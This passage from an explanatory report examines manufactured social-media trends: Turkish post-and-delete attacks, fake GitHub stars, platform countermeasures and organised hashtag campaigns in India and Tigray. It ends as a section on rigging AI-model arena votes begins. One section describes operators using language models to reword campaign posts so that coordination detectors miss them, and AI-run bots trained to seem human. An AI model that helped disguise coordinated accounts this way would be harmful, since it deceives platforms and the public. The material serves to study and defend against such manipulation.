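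The cut-off is the weakest part of the method because every dataset has a strongest 0.5% of links, even if nobody in it is coordinating. A sounder test would compare the observed links with a null model, an estimate of how similar accounts would be by chance. For example, one could shuffle the retweets among accounts many times and count how often a similarity of 0.97 appears. Pacheco and colleagues left this for future work, and Mannocci and colleagues found that the field still has no agreed null model.

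Requiring two traces at once also reduces mistakes. Magelinski and colleagues noticed that shared hashtags often linked people with opposite views, so they also tried counting only posts that shared, for example, both a hashtag and a link. They warn that an attacker can make an innocent account look coordinated by surrounding it with accounts that behave the same way. Partly for this reason, they want people to review the results and users to have a right of appeal.

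### A nearly perfect rule for one attack

Elmas and colleagues could find Turkey's fake trends without a network, because the attackers left such a distinctive mark. In the random 1% sample of tweets, their rule flagged a trend if it met two conditions:

1. attackers had posted and deleted at least four nonsense tweets about it;
2. they had deleted more than 45% of all the nonsense tweets about it.

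The software classified a tweet as nonsense if it began with a lower-case letter, had two to nine words besides the slogan, and contained only letters, brackets and emojis. The team set the rule using trends up to early 2019 and tested it on 851 later trends, 195 of which were attacked. The rule had 100% precision and 98.9% recall.

Those figures somewhat overstate how well the rule works, because most of the labels came from a round in which the annotators themselves looked for bursts of deleted nonsense tweets, the same clue the rule uses. The bigger limitation is that the rule describes the habits of one group of attackers at one time. In 2014, attackers in Turkey often inserted their slogans into famous quotations, or into a story cut up into tweets, and did not delete the tweets afterwards, so the rule would have missed those attacks. News reports from the time describe Twitter starting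 to fight the bots, which may be why the attackers changed their method.

Elmas and colleagues also tried broader rules. One ignored the wording and counted deleted tweets that contained the slogan but no links, mentions or other hashtags. It had a recall of 95.7%. Another used only the number and share of deletions, and had a recall of 64.2%. Both kept 100% precision on the Turkish test.

The first of these broader rules lost that precision when the team applied it to other countries. It flagged 120 hashtags, none of which the team could confidently call an attack. One was #GamesOfThrones, which many viewers had presumably typed by mistake and then deleted. All these rules depend on deletions, so an attacker who leaves the tweets up escapes them.

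### Why a good detector still accuses genuine users

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common fakes are to begin with. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of the genuine accounts. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so more than half of the accounts it flags are genuine. If r is the recall, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, then

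precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Precision here is 49%. In the Turkish data, attackers were behind about one in five of the trends in the larger labelled sample. At that base rate, a detector with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of 96%. Judging trends can therefore be much safer than judging accounts, at least in a country where many trends are fake.

To reach 95% precision when only 1% of accounts are fake, the detector could raise only 500 false alarms, or about one for every 2,000 genuine accounts. Flagging only accounts that also fail a second test can achieve this. If the second test performs as well as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 9,025 fake accounts and 99 genuine ones will fail both, for a precision of 99%. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, a volunteer who posts the same notice from three club accounts at once may fail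 both a timing test and a wording test. The same arithmetic applies to detecting suspicious voters on an arena.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lets users give projects stars, which are similar to likes. Developers use star counts to choose between projects, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. The site also has a Trending page, where AI projects compete for attention with all other projects.

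To find fake stars, He and colleagues searched the 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. They reasoned that a merchant selling stars must either use throwaway accounts or reuse the same accounts on many projects quickly enough to deliver on time. Their tool, StarScout, detects throwaways by looking for accounts that starred a single project and took at most one other action, on the same project and the same day. To detect reused accounts, it runs CopyCatch to find groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

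StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep test. But a fake star does not prove that the project's owner bought it. Many very popular projects had a few, probably because the fake accounts starred them as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept a project only if it had more than 50 fake stars in a single month, these were more than half of that month's stars, and fake stars made up more than 10% of all the stars it had ever received. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

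To measure recall, the team used a known malware campaign that had relied on fake stars. StarScout found 81% of its 847 projects and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. Precision was harder to measure, since nobody can look at a star and tell whether it is fake. The researchers instead checked how many of the flagged projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025:

| | Flagged by StarScout | Random comparison |
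|---|---|---|
| Projects gone | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts gone | 57% | 4% |

This is good evidence that most of the flagged projects were doing something wrong, though GitHub may have removed many for malware or piracy rather than for their stars. The evidence about accounts is weaker. Only 49% of the accounts that the lockstep test flagged were gone. GitHub may have missed the rest, or the test may have flagged real people. The throwaway test was unreliable by itself. Only 14% of the projects it flagged had disappeared, but the figure rose to 79% after the team applied the further conditions on fake stars.

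At the peak, in July 2024, nearly 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign. Yet only 78 of the 18,617 projects flagged for such campaigns appeared on the Trending page. AI projects were the largest group among the 78, with 25. According to He and colleagues, the low total suggests that GitHub's trending algorithm filters out most fake popularity. That may be right, but their archive of the Trending page covered only five programming languages. Most of the flagged projects were also active for less than ten days, and some may never have had enough stars to trend.

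He and colleagues avoided naming the projects they had flagged, except for obvious malware. Even if StarScout were 99% precise, about 180 of the flagged projects would be innocent. The researchers consider statistical patterns like these too weak to justify punishing anyone without further evidence, such as the network addresses behind the accounts, which GitHub has but outside researchers do not.

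### Accounts run by language models

Campaigns can use language models to remove much of the evidence of coordination from their text. To test this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, had a language model write several campaigns and inserted them among 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts, so they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors based on identical text, shared links or close timing failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped its links or staggered its posts.

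A detector that compared the meanings of messages did better. It uses a model to turn each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they are in different languages. It found loud campaigns, including translated ones, but missed quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged some political perspectives more often than others, so a platform that used it to remove accounts could end up favouring one side of a war.

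Another reason timing was a difficult signal on Telegram is that channels there routinely forward one another's posts. About one forward in ten happened within roughly two minutes of the original, so two channels that publish the same thing almost simultaneously may just be following the same source.

Other experiments, run in simulation, suggest that AI agents leave traces of their own when they coordinate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 40 ordinary users and 10 campaigners, all played by language models. The campaigners had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. When the researchers told them who their teammates were, the campaigners formed a denser network, wrote more similar posts and reshared the same content more, which are patterns that a coordination network picks up.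 Knowing their teammates had nearly as much effect as meeting regularly to vote on strategy.

An operator who knows about these patterns can try to remove them. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AI-run bots to form more human-like social connections, and text-based and network-based detectors both became much worse at spotting them. Researchers are also building detectors for AI-run accounts, such as *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines signals from text and behaviour.

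Simulated results need some caution because they can overstate or understate how well detectors work. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which language models wrote the ordinary messages. Every detector failed there because those messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the campaign didn't stand out.

Unlike trend spammers, the Telegram campaigns also did not need to post in a burst. If an operator spread the 390 extra posts that gave an obscure topic a score of 123 evenly over a day, the topic would score only about 5 in each hour. All the posts must still contain the slogan, however well a language model varies the other words. Genuine users will share the slogan too once it catches on, so one shared slogan isn't enough to identify the operator's accounts. But if the operator uses the same few hundred accounts for several clients, those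 accounts will have a series of obscure slogans in common, and rewriting the posts doesn't hide that.

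## What do platforms do to keep a fake trend off the list?

Once a detector flags suspected spam, the platform still has to act. It can leave the suspect posts out of the count, keep a topic off the list, suspend the accounts, or redesign the list so that spammers gain less from appearing on it. The best evidence on how well these measures work comes from Turkey, because Elmas and colleagues had several years of data on the attackers there and could see how they adapted.

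### Deciding which posts count

X ignores posts from new accounts with few followers, but operators can buy old accounts. *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes vendors who sell older accounts because buyers value them more. One account it examined reposted technology news in 2011, then became active again in April 2024 to post Chinese narratives. Filtering by account age therefore makes a fake trend more expensive but still possible.

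A rate limit caps how much one person or account can add to the count. Google says that Google Trends, its public tool for charting how often people search for a term, drops repeated searches by the same person over a short period. In the earlier example, 39 accounts posting ten times each gave an obscure topic a burst score of 123. If the platform counted each account only once, the score would be about 12, and the operator would need 390 accounts to reach 123 again. Such a limit would have hurt the spammers on Weibo, who relied on repeated retweets, but would have had no effect in Turkey, where each account posted the slogan only once per attack.

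The obvious remedy in Turkey was to check whether the counted tweets still existed. The attackers had usually deleted their tweets before the slogan reached the list, so a recount then would have found almost none of them. Attackers could respond by leaving their tweets up, but then the accounts' owners would notice them and other users could report them, so the attackers would risk losing a large share of their hijacked accounts.

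Elmas and colleagues also suggested going further and heavily penalising a topic for each deleted tweet, but this seems riskier. People delete tweets for innocent reasons, as with the misspelt #GamesOfThrones, and an attacker could push a rival's genuine trend off the list by posting about it and deleting the posts. Subtracting deleted posts avoids both problems. Another suggestion was to show users that deleted tweets had once contained the slogan, much as Reddit leaves a visible mark where someone has deleted a comment.

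YouTube's charts depend on views, which anyone can buy legitimately by advertising, so YouTube excludes views from its ads. It also considers where views come from and how a video performs compared with the same channel's other recent uploads.

### What a paid tick costs a spammer

Identity checks could in principle stop a Sybil attack if they limited each person to one account. Payment is a weaker test, because one person can pay many times. Twitter used to give its blue tick to prominent accounts after checking who ran them, but in late 2022 it began selling the tick for $8 a month.

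At that price, ticks for 200 accounts would cost $1,600 a month, far more than the €2.60 it would have cost to buy the cheapest 200 accounts outright in the 2025 test purchases. But an operator who ran one campaign a day could spread the fee over 30 clients, at about $53 each, and would pay nothing extra for hijacked accounts that already had ticks. The fee protects the list only if the platform gives less weight to accounts that don't pay, and X's description of Trends does not mention verification.

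The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, partly over its "verified" tick. This was its first decision against a company for breaking the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that anyone can pay for the tick without X meaningfully checking them (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). It concluded that this deceives users and exposes them to more scams, including impersonation fraud (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026).

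Those findings show that a tick is poor evidence of identity, but not how many fake accounts the fee deters. Some spammers evidently found the fee worth paying, and when payment also buys prominence, they can treat it as an advertising cost. In 2023 X gave paying accounts priority in the replies beneath posts. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes how spambots used that priority to put sexual advertisements under popular posts and crowd out genuine replies.

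The EU announced on 15 July 2026 that it had accepted X's proposed corrective measures, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision behind the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

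### Keeping a topic off the list

A platform can also let the posts count and intervene when a topic is about to appear. According to its FAQ, X may keep a topic out of Trends if it breaks the site's rules, contains profanity or adult references, or threatens the privacy of minors or victims of serious crimes. X makes exceptions for newsworthy topics. The posts stay up, and people can still search for them. Parts of the FAQ still refer to the 2020 American election, so some details may be out of date.

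Blocking words probably stopped some of the Turkish attacks, but it can also block legitimate topics. In 2020 Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, from trending, according to a Guardian report that Elmas and colleagues cite. Attackers can also reword a slogan. The Turkish advertisers often promoted the same business repeatedly with slightly different keywords, perhaps because they believed the algorithm favoured new ones.

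X may also hold a topic back temporarily until more context is available. Delay is a promising defence against a short burst, provided the platform checks something in the meantime. If Twitter had required half an hour of sustained activity and counted only tweets that still existed at the end, most of the Turkish attacks would have failed. This rule would have delayed few ordinary trends, since they typically reached the list about an hour after the tweets that drove them. But it would have delayed some sudden news, such as an earthquake, which people want a trending list to show quickly.

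Human reviewers can use the waiting time to look into why a topic is trending. X says it monitors Trends manually and adds explanations, such as a headline or a representative post. YouTube had staff do a final check of its former Trending page in the United States and some other places, mainly to keep out inappropriate videos. Reviewers only need to check topics that are about to reach a visible position, which is far less work than checking every post. But they would need access to deleted posts to recognise an attack like the Turkish ones.

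Human review can also draw accusations of bias, as it did at Facebook, where a team of editors ran the Trending section. In May 2016, former contractors told the technology site Gizmodo that colleagues had kept conservative news off the list. Facebook said it found no evidence of systematic bias. That August, it replaced the editors with a more automated system, and within days the list carried a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

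Users can also report fake trends. X says on its help page that reporting a trend as "harmful or spammy" can affect the trends shown across the site, but it doesn't say how many reports this takes. Reports arrive only after people have seen the topic, and an operator with hundreds of accounts can file hundreds of reports against a rival. The platform therefore has to judge whether reports are credible, much as it does with posts.

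### Why a platform may hide what it has caught

An attacker can learn which accounts a platform has flagged by seeing which fake trends it blocks. Suppose an attacker divides 1,000 accounts into five groups of 200 and has each group push a different invented slogan. If four slogans reach the list and the fifth does not, the platform has probably flagged the fifth group. The attacker can see this within minutes if the list refreshes every five minutes, and can then replace those accounts or change their behaviour and try again.

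Google has ways of detecting automated searches and attempts to spam its search results, but says it may keep these searches in its Trends data "as a security measure". According to Google, filtering them out would help spammers work out that they had been identified, and would make it harder to keep their activity out of other search products where accurate data matter more. A spammer who sees the public Trends graph rise cannot tell whether Google is ignoring the same searches elsewhere.

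This makes the graph less accurate, and Google warns that Trends is "not a perfect mirror of search activity". Google can accept this because it is giving up some accuracy in one product to protect another. A social platform that left a fake topic on its trending list for the same reason would give the attacker the exposure the client had paid for. It could still make removals less informative to the attacker, for example by removing suspect topics after an unpredictable delay, but the attacker would get some exposure in the meantime. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because people who don't know that a platform is ignoring their activity have no reason to appeal.

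Twitter may have done nearly the reverse of what Google does. It displayed an estimated tweet count beside some trends. Attacked trends had more surviving tweets in the public sample than other trends (a median of 166 against 64), but Twitter displayed lower counts for them (18,000 against 27,000). Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter was excluding bot-like accounts from the displayed counts. If so, it already had information that could have kept many of these topics off the list but wasn't using it for that purpose. This remains a guess, because nobody outside the company knew how it calculated the counts.

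### Suspending the accounts

The researchers reported the Turkish attacks to Twitter in July 2019, with a detailed description of the method and the accounts. Twitter acknowledged that the attacks existed. When the researchers wrote again in June 2020, Twitter said it would pass the information to the relevant team. The researchers saw no sign of progress after that, and the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

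Twitter was removing accounts during this time, but by July 2020 it had suspended only 27,731 of the 108,682 attack accounts in the study, about a quarter. Another 21,106 no longer existed, possibly because their owners had deleted them, which brought the share that had gone to 44.9%. Accounts that had attacked in 2019 were more likely to remain, with 71.6% still active in July 2020.

In June 2020 Twitter also announced that it had removed 7,340 fake and hijacked accounts in Turkey, which it called a centralised network. Elmas and colleagues could match only 77 of them to the trend attacks, but they had just 1% of tweets and would have missed many. A Stanford University report released with the announcement described campaigns to press the government for policy changes, but not the post-and-delete attack on Trends. Twitter was removing accounts but had not fixed the flaw that let them create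 fake trends.

Suspending the accounts also meant punishing victims, who owned many of them. Twitter couldn't stop the attacks by shutting down a malicious app, because the tweets came through its own official apps. On 1 February 2019, 1,887 attack accounts fell silent and two of the six clusters stopped attacking, although about 80% of their accounts stayed on the platform. Twitter may have found a better method, such as logging the attackers out or blocking their network addresses, or the operators may have had problems of their own. By April, attackers were using three new clusters.

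Whether suspensions deter anyone depends on the economics. Roughly,

cost of accounts per attack = accounts used × price of each ÷ attacks each account survives

A 2020 BBC report, which Elmas and colleagues cite, put the price of a fake trend in Saudi Arabia at about £150. At that price, a seller using 200 accounts could discard them all after one attack and still cover their cost if each account cost less than 75p. Suspending accounts after an attack therefore works much better alongside filters that make cheap accounts useless. Used alone, it seems to delay further attacks, as it did in Turkey after the purge of March 2022.

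### X's takedown of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found the bot farm mentioned earlier, which had about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X did not say how many people the posts had reached or what the other accounts were doing.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for the posts in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, capacityauction. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, many of which linked to local news about the electricity market. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Each account had posted two or three times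 before X suspended it, and Linvill thinks X probably acted before the accounts could gain followers.

This is some evidence that X can catch fake accounts quickly. It also means that X had stopped these accounts about seven months before it announced the discovery. But campaigns of this kind often fail even when the platform doesn't intervene. Renée DiResta, who used to study takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that six Chinese and Iranian networks targeting the 2022 American midterm elections posted 705,864 tweets before Twitter removed them, and that 84% of those tweets got no likes. A campaign's failure to find an audience is therefore weak evidence that X's defences stopped it.

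Low engagement is even weaker evidence that a campaign failed when the target is a trending list. The Turkish attack tweets put slogans at number one without needing any readers. The effect on the list depends on whether the platform counted the posts before it removed the accounts. X has published nothing about whether it counted the bot farm's posts, and the ones Linvill found do not look like an attempt to make a topic trend.

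The size of the takedown doesn't establish what share of fake accounts X catches, because the total is unknown. The 200,000 accounts removed would be 80% of a total of 250,000 but only 4% of five million. A total in the millions is plausible. In *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, Zhang (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said in January 2026 that the Chinese government had a pool of 5–10 million accounts registered before he tightened the sign-up process. Zhang also notes that Twitter suspended another network of about 200,000 accounts in August 2019, so removals on this scale have not exhausted the supply.

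Outside researchers could once check more of this. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford group published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence campaigns, often using data the platforms had supplied. In 2026, X did not name the accounts or their operators. The Commission's 2025 decision found that X had failed to give researchers the access to public data that EU law requires.

### Personalising the list, or closing it

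A place on a single national list is valuable because everyone in the country sees it. X now personalises Trends by default, so a betting site's slogan may reach mainly people with related interests. This probably makes a fake trend less valuable to many clients, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. It could also help an advertiser who wants that audience. X presents personalisation as a way to make trends relevant, not as a defence against spam.

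Personalised lists are also harder for outsiders to monitor. Elmas and colleagues could count fake trends in Turkey because they could download the same top 50 that everyone there could see. With millions of different lists, a researcher would need to know what each user saw.

Some platforms have closed their lists altogether. Facebook removed Trending in June 2018, though its announcement did not mention manipulation. Hardiman (2018) wrote in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that the feature was available in only five countries, supplied less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average, and seemed less and less useful to people. CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) argued that the long controversy over how Facebook chose and filtered topics was probably another reason. One of the replacements Facebook was testing let 80 publishers label their own posts as breaking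 news, so a spammer would not be able to use fake accounts to vote for which posts got the label.

YouTube removed its Trending page on 21 July 2025. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said that visits had fallen significantly, especially over the previous five years, and that a single list of viral videos no longer captured the many small trends in different communities. It did not cite manipulation either, so these closures are poor evidence that trending lists are impossible to defend.

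YouTube still ranks videos publicly, but now in separate charts for categories such as music videos and film trailers. Everyone in a country sees the same charts. A narrower chart may take fewer views to climb. Goncalves and Ng, who archived the general page's last three years in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022–2025)*, note that the page gave researchers a rare common baseline for studying what drew attention worldwide.

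## When real people coordinate, is the trend false?

Even if a platform removed every automated and hijacked account, organisers could still create a trend by asking real supporters to post at the same time. The best-documented example comes from India's general election of April and May 2019, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won.

### Trend alerts in the Indian election

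Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Trend Alert*, joined 664 WhatsApp groups that supported the BJP or Modi and searched them for messages that mentioned a Twitter hashtag and linked to a Google document. They found these "trend alerts" for 75 hashtags. Each alert gave a date, a time and a reason to take part. The linked documents, called tweet banks, held an average of 60 ready-made tweets each.

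The researchers compared the tweet banks with 2.4 million tweets from 244,000 users to see who had used the banks. Their software ignored hashtags, links, usernames and punctuation, then looked for identical text, allowing up to five changed characters in longer tweets. It found 82,200 tweets with ready-made content. The method missed supporters who wrote their own tweets or heavily reworded the samples, so the participant counts are minimums.

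In one alert, supporters were asked to post #ModiMeinHaiDum (roughly, "Modi is strong and committed") at 9 a.m. on 19 March 2019. The first tweet appeared at 7:47, from a user who described himself as a member of the BJP's social media arm, the IT cell. Activity rose sharply at about 8:50. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 tweets from the tweet bank, or about seven each. By 9:30 the hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, and it stayed on the trending list for eight hours. It drew 46,000 tweets that day, and 416 users posted from the bank.

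Of the 75 campaigns, 69 (92%) reached the national list, where they stayed for about ten hours. On average, only 141 people copied tweets from the bank. The 92% success rate is better evidence than the 94.8% from Turkey, because the researchers found the campaigns through their plans and would have seen the failures too. It may still be somewhat high, since widely forwarded alerts were more likely both to reach the researchers' groups and to succeed.

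Most participants joined only one or two campaigns, and Jakesch and colleagues found no evidence that anyone paid them. But the 3% who joined more than five posted 21% of the ready-made tweets. Of the 50 users who joined more than ten, 16 said they belonged to the IT cell and six were official accounts of senior BJP politicians. The party was certainly involved, because Modi's official app offered tweets from the same banks for 42 of the campaigns.

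The 75 campaigns were probably a small part of the total. The researchers checked hashtags named after India's 50 largest cities, and repeated text made up more than 20% of tweets in almost none of them. It exceeded 20% in all 75 campaigns and in 1,131 of the hashtags that at least five known participants had used. In 624 of those 1,131, it exceeded 35%.

The researchers also found similar alerts in groups supporting the rival Congress party, and BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How People In India Are Manipulating Twitter Trends* describes critics of the BJP using the method before the election.

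### Five standards for a false trend

Protest movements use the same method. In November 2020, war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region and the government cut off the internet there. Lwam Gidey, a student in the United States who could not reach her family, worked with her sister to build Stand With Tigray, a website that supplied tweets for people to copy, according to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Dueling Information Campaigns* (2021).

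The following February, Amnesty International reported a massacre in the city of Axum. That day 5,850 accounts posted nearly 90,000 original tweets with the hashtag #AxumMassacre, according to DFRLab's *Ethiopian diaspora groups organize click-to-tweet Tigray campaigns amid information scarcity* (2021). Two-thirds of the accounts were less than four months old. DFRLab found no sign of automation and thought real people ran the accounts.

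For a third case, imagine a fan club whose members agree to post a singer's name at nine o'clock on her birthday. Platforms and researchers have proposed several standards for calling a campaign false, and they give different answers in these three cases:

| The trend is false if... | Party campaign (India) | Fan club | Protest (Tigray) |
|---|---|---|---|
| accounts hide who runs them | Mostly no | No | Mostly no |
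| a central group directs it | Yes | Yes, loosely | Yes, loosely |
| organisers pay participants | No evidence of it | No | No |
| people post copied text | Yes | Only if the club supplies it | Yes |
| organisers want it to look spontaneous | Some signs | No | Little sign |

**False identity.** Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, treats false identities as central to what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A platform can apply this standard without judging anyone's cause. But real people can create a false count too. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok inflated the expected turnout for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, by reserving tickets they did not plan to use. As Mannocci and colleagues recount, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this, because the teenagers had not used fake accounts or tried to mislead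 Facebook users. A platform that applies the standard can also condemn people with good reason to hide their names, such as Arab Spring protesters who concealed theirs from the police.

**Central direction.** Jakesch and colleagues conclude that the Indian campaigns were not a grassroots movement, because an organisation in the background chose the hashtags and wrote the words. But trade unions and charities also direct their members, and about 20 regular volunteers organised Stand With Tigray's campaigns. Direction is a matter of degree, ranging from a single operator controlling a network of bots to people copying a meme without any plan. The small investors who used Reddit to drive up GameStop's share price in January 2021 fall in between.

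In 2020 Twitter suspended or restricted about 70 accounts that promoted Michael Bloomberg, then a Democratic presidential candidate, the Deccan Herald reported. Some belonged to campaign workers who earned $2,500 a month and posted identical messages, according to Fox 5 DC's *Twitter suspends 70 Bloomberg-boosting accounts posting identical messages of support*. Whether people were paid is a clearer dividing line than whether they were directed, but it is a poor guide to whether they meant what they posted. Unpaid people may post under pressure (one Indian alert ended with "Your cooperation is expected"), and paid workers may believe everything they post.

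**Copied text** is the easiest standard to check. X's *Authenticity* (2025), its current policy, bans repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical messages, but allows "authentically coordinating with others" for a cause if this breaks no other rule. The ban on copying is hardest on newcomers. Stand With Tigray told DFRLab that most of the people who used its tweets did not understand Twitter. In early 2021, Twitter seems to have suspended more accounts for copying tweets or posting too often. The rule misses anyone who rewords the text, and Indian organisers asked supporters to "alter it a bit".

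**Intent to look spontaneous** is the closest of the five to the meaning of astroturfing. The request to alter the tweets looks like an attempt to make them seem independent, although the organisers may only have wanted to avoid the spam filter. There is also evidence against such intent, since anyone could join the WhatsApp groups through a public link and the app openly listed the campaigns as volunteer tasks.

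Judging intent can be dangerous when those judging it have a stake in the answer. During India's farmers' protests in 2021, the climate activist Greta Thunberg tweeted a "toolkit", a shared document with hashtags and suggestions for supporters. According to The Caravan's *How the “toolkit” FIR connects the contents of Google documents* (2021), Delhi police treated it as part of a global conspiracy and arrested Disha Ravi, a 22-year-old activist they accused of helping to create it. Scroll.in's *‘Can’t jail citizens just for disagreeing with government’* reports that a judge later granted Ravi bail and held that editing "an innocuous toolkit" was not an offence.

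Researchers have become good at using software to detect coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic, according to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025). The standards mostly concern who people were and why they acted, but the posts show only what they did.

### What a place on the list adds

It is normally hard to measure how much attention a trending list creates, because a major event such as the Super Bowl both puts a hashtag on the list and makes people tweet about it. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by studying manufactured trends, which had no outside event behind them. The study used 418 hashtags from the Turkish attacks, all from July 2019, and the 75 Indian hashtags.

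They first removed the tweets that the campaigns themselves had produced, then sorted the remaining users by how they had probably found the hashtag. If an account that someone followed had already used it, the researchers assumed that the person had seen it there. Otherwise, they assumed that the person had found it on the trending list. They then counted tweets from this second group in five-minute periods before and after the hashtag was listed, using a model that can be simplified as

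log(expected tweets) = hashtag's usual level + λ × listed + change over time + effect of exposure through followed accounts

Here "listed" is 1 once the hashtag is on the list and 0 before. Being listed multiplies the number of tweets by e^λ. For Turkey, λ was 0.82, so tweets rose by about 130%. For India, it was 0.51, so they rose by about 66%.

These percentages amount to only about one extra tweet per minute, and the effect faded quickly. Even if it had lasted all eight hours, #ModiMeinHaiDum would have gained about 480 tweets, or 1% of its total for the day. In Turkey, moving into the top ten added only another 4%, which could easily be chance.

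The Indian result is less certain because the researchers knew only to within an hour when each hashtag reached the list. When they left out the uncertain hour, the estimate was similar but no longer clearly different from zero. The estimate may also be too low, because once the BJP's main account used a hashtag, the method stopped crediting the list with any tweets from that account's followers, who numbered 17.4 million by 2022. But it could be too high if Twitter's recommendations showed the hashtag to some people whose tweets the method credited to the list.

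More importantly, the study counts people who tweeted, while a campaign may care more about people who only read, such as a betting site's potential customers or a party's potential voters. The list also reached new audiences in India. About 40% of the followers of people who seemed to have found a hashtag on the list had not seen it before, compared with 20% for people who had found it through accounts they followed, although the first group had fewer connections. News outlets also picked up 32 of the 75 hashtags, but nobody has measured how much of that coverage happened because the hashtags were on the list.

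### Leave the campaign alone, or stop counting it?

The people in these campaigns mostly believed what they posted, and acting together is an ordinary part of politics. Coordination matters most to groups with little money. An article on the political science site Good Authority calls ready-made tweets a standard method for activists who cannot afford the public relations firms that governments hire. In the Tigray conflict, the Ethiopian government had spent about $375,000 on U.S. lobbying by August 2021, compared with about $40,000 by Tigrayan groups.

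Opponents can also use enforcement against each other. Both sides in that conflict organised mass reports of each other's accounts, and some important pro-government accounts disappeared for weeks. Since appearing on the trending list seems to produce few extra tweets, a platform might reasonably decide that policing sincere supporters does more harm than good.

The main argument for discounting such campaigns is that a trending list is supposed to show what the public is talking about. About 34 million Indians used Twitter in 2019, yet a few hundred organised supporters could get a hashtag onto the national list, displacing another topic. The method also favours the best-organised group, which in India was the governing party. Once one side uses it, rivals have a reason to copy it, as Ethiopian government supporters did, and the list increasingly measures who can mobilise people on schedule.

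The two arguments are easier to reconcile because a platform can stop counting a post without removing it or punishing its author. X's policy lists exclusion from trends and suspension as separate penalties. Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* describes reducing the distribution of posts when many seemingly unrelated accounts coordinate to spread the same content. One stated aim is to keep the Feed "representative of the whole community".

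The simplest discount is a rate limit that counts each account once. Suppose #ModiMeinHaiDum would normally have drawn ten tweets in the period up to 9:05. The 500 ready-made tweets give it a burst score of 155, but counting only the 68 people who posted them lowers the score to 18. Over the full day, #AxumMassacre would fall from nearly 90,000 tweets to 5,850 people, still a large number. A platform can apply this limit without taking a view on Modi or Tigray.

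Other filters would treat the two campaigns less fairly. Merging identical tweets would hurt both, and excluding new accounts with few followers could remove up to two-thirds of the people who posted about Axum, many of whom had joined Twitter because of the war. A platform that wants to measure public attention should be cautious about excluding people because their accounts are new.

### Honest answers from a lopsided sample

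Counting each person only once does not make a poll representative. Suppose 400 people in a town prefer one candidate and 600 prefer another. If a tenth of each group answers an open poll, the 40 to 60 result matches the town. If the first candidate's supporters organise and half of them answer, while the other group's response stays the same, the result is 200 to 60, or 77% for the first candidate. The poll is then badly wrong about the town, even though nobody lied, voted twice or broke a rule.

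A platform therefore has to decide separately whether to punish the person behind a post or vote and whether, and how heavily, to count that input. Whether the person behaved honestly and within the rules matters for the first decision, while the second depends on what the ranking is presented as measuring. The poll above would be accurate if it were presented only as showing which side had turned out more supporters, and #ModiMeinHaiDum would have belonged on a list of the day's best-organised campaigns. The same applies to a ranking of AI models, where people can cast honest votes but choose prompts that suit the model they want to win.

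## Can votes on an AI arena be rigged, and do anti-spam defences help?

An arena's main protection against dishonest votes is hiding which model wrote each answer, so that someone who wants to promote a particular model can't tell which of the two answers to pick. A trending list has no similar protection, because a spammer always knows which slogan to post. But hiding the models' names works only if the answers don't reveal which model wrote them, and in experiments they usually do.

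### Recognising a model by its answers

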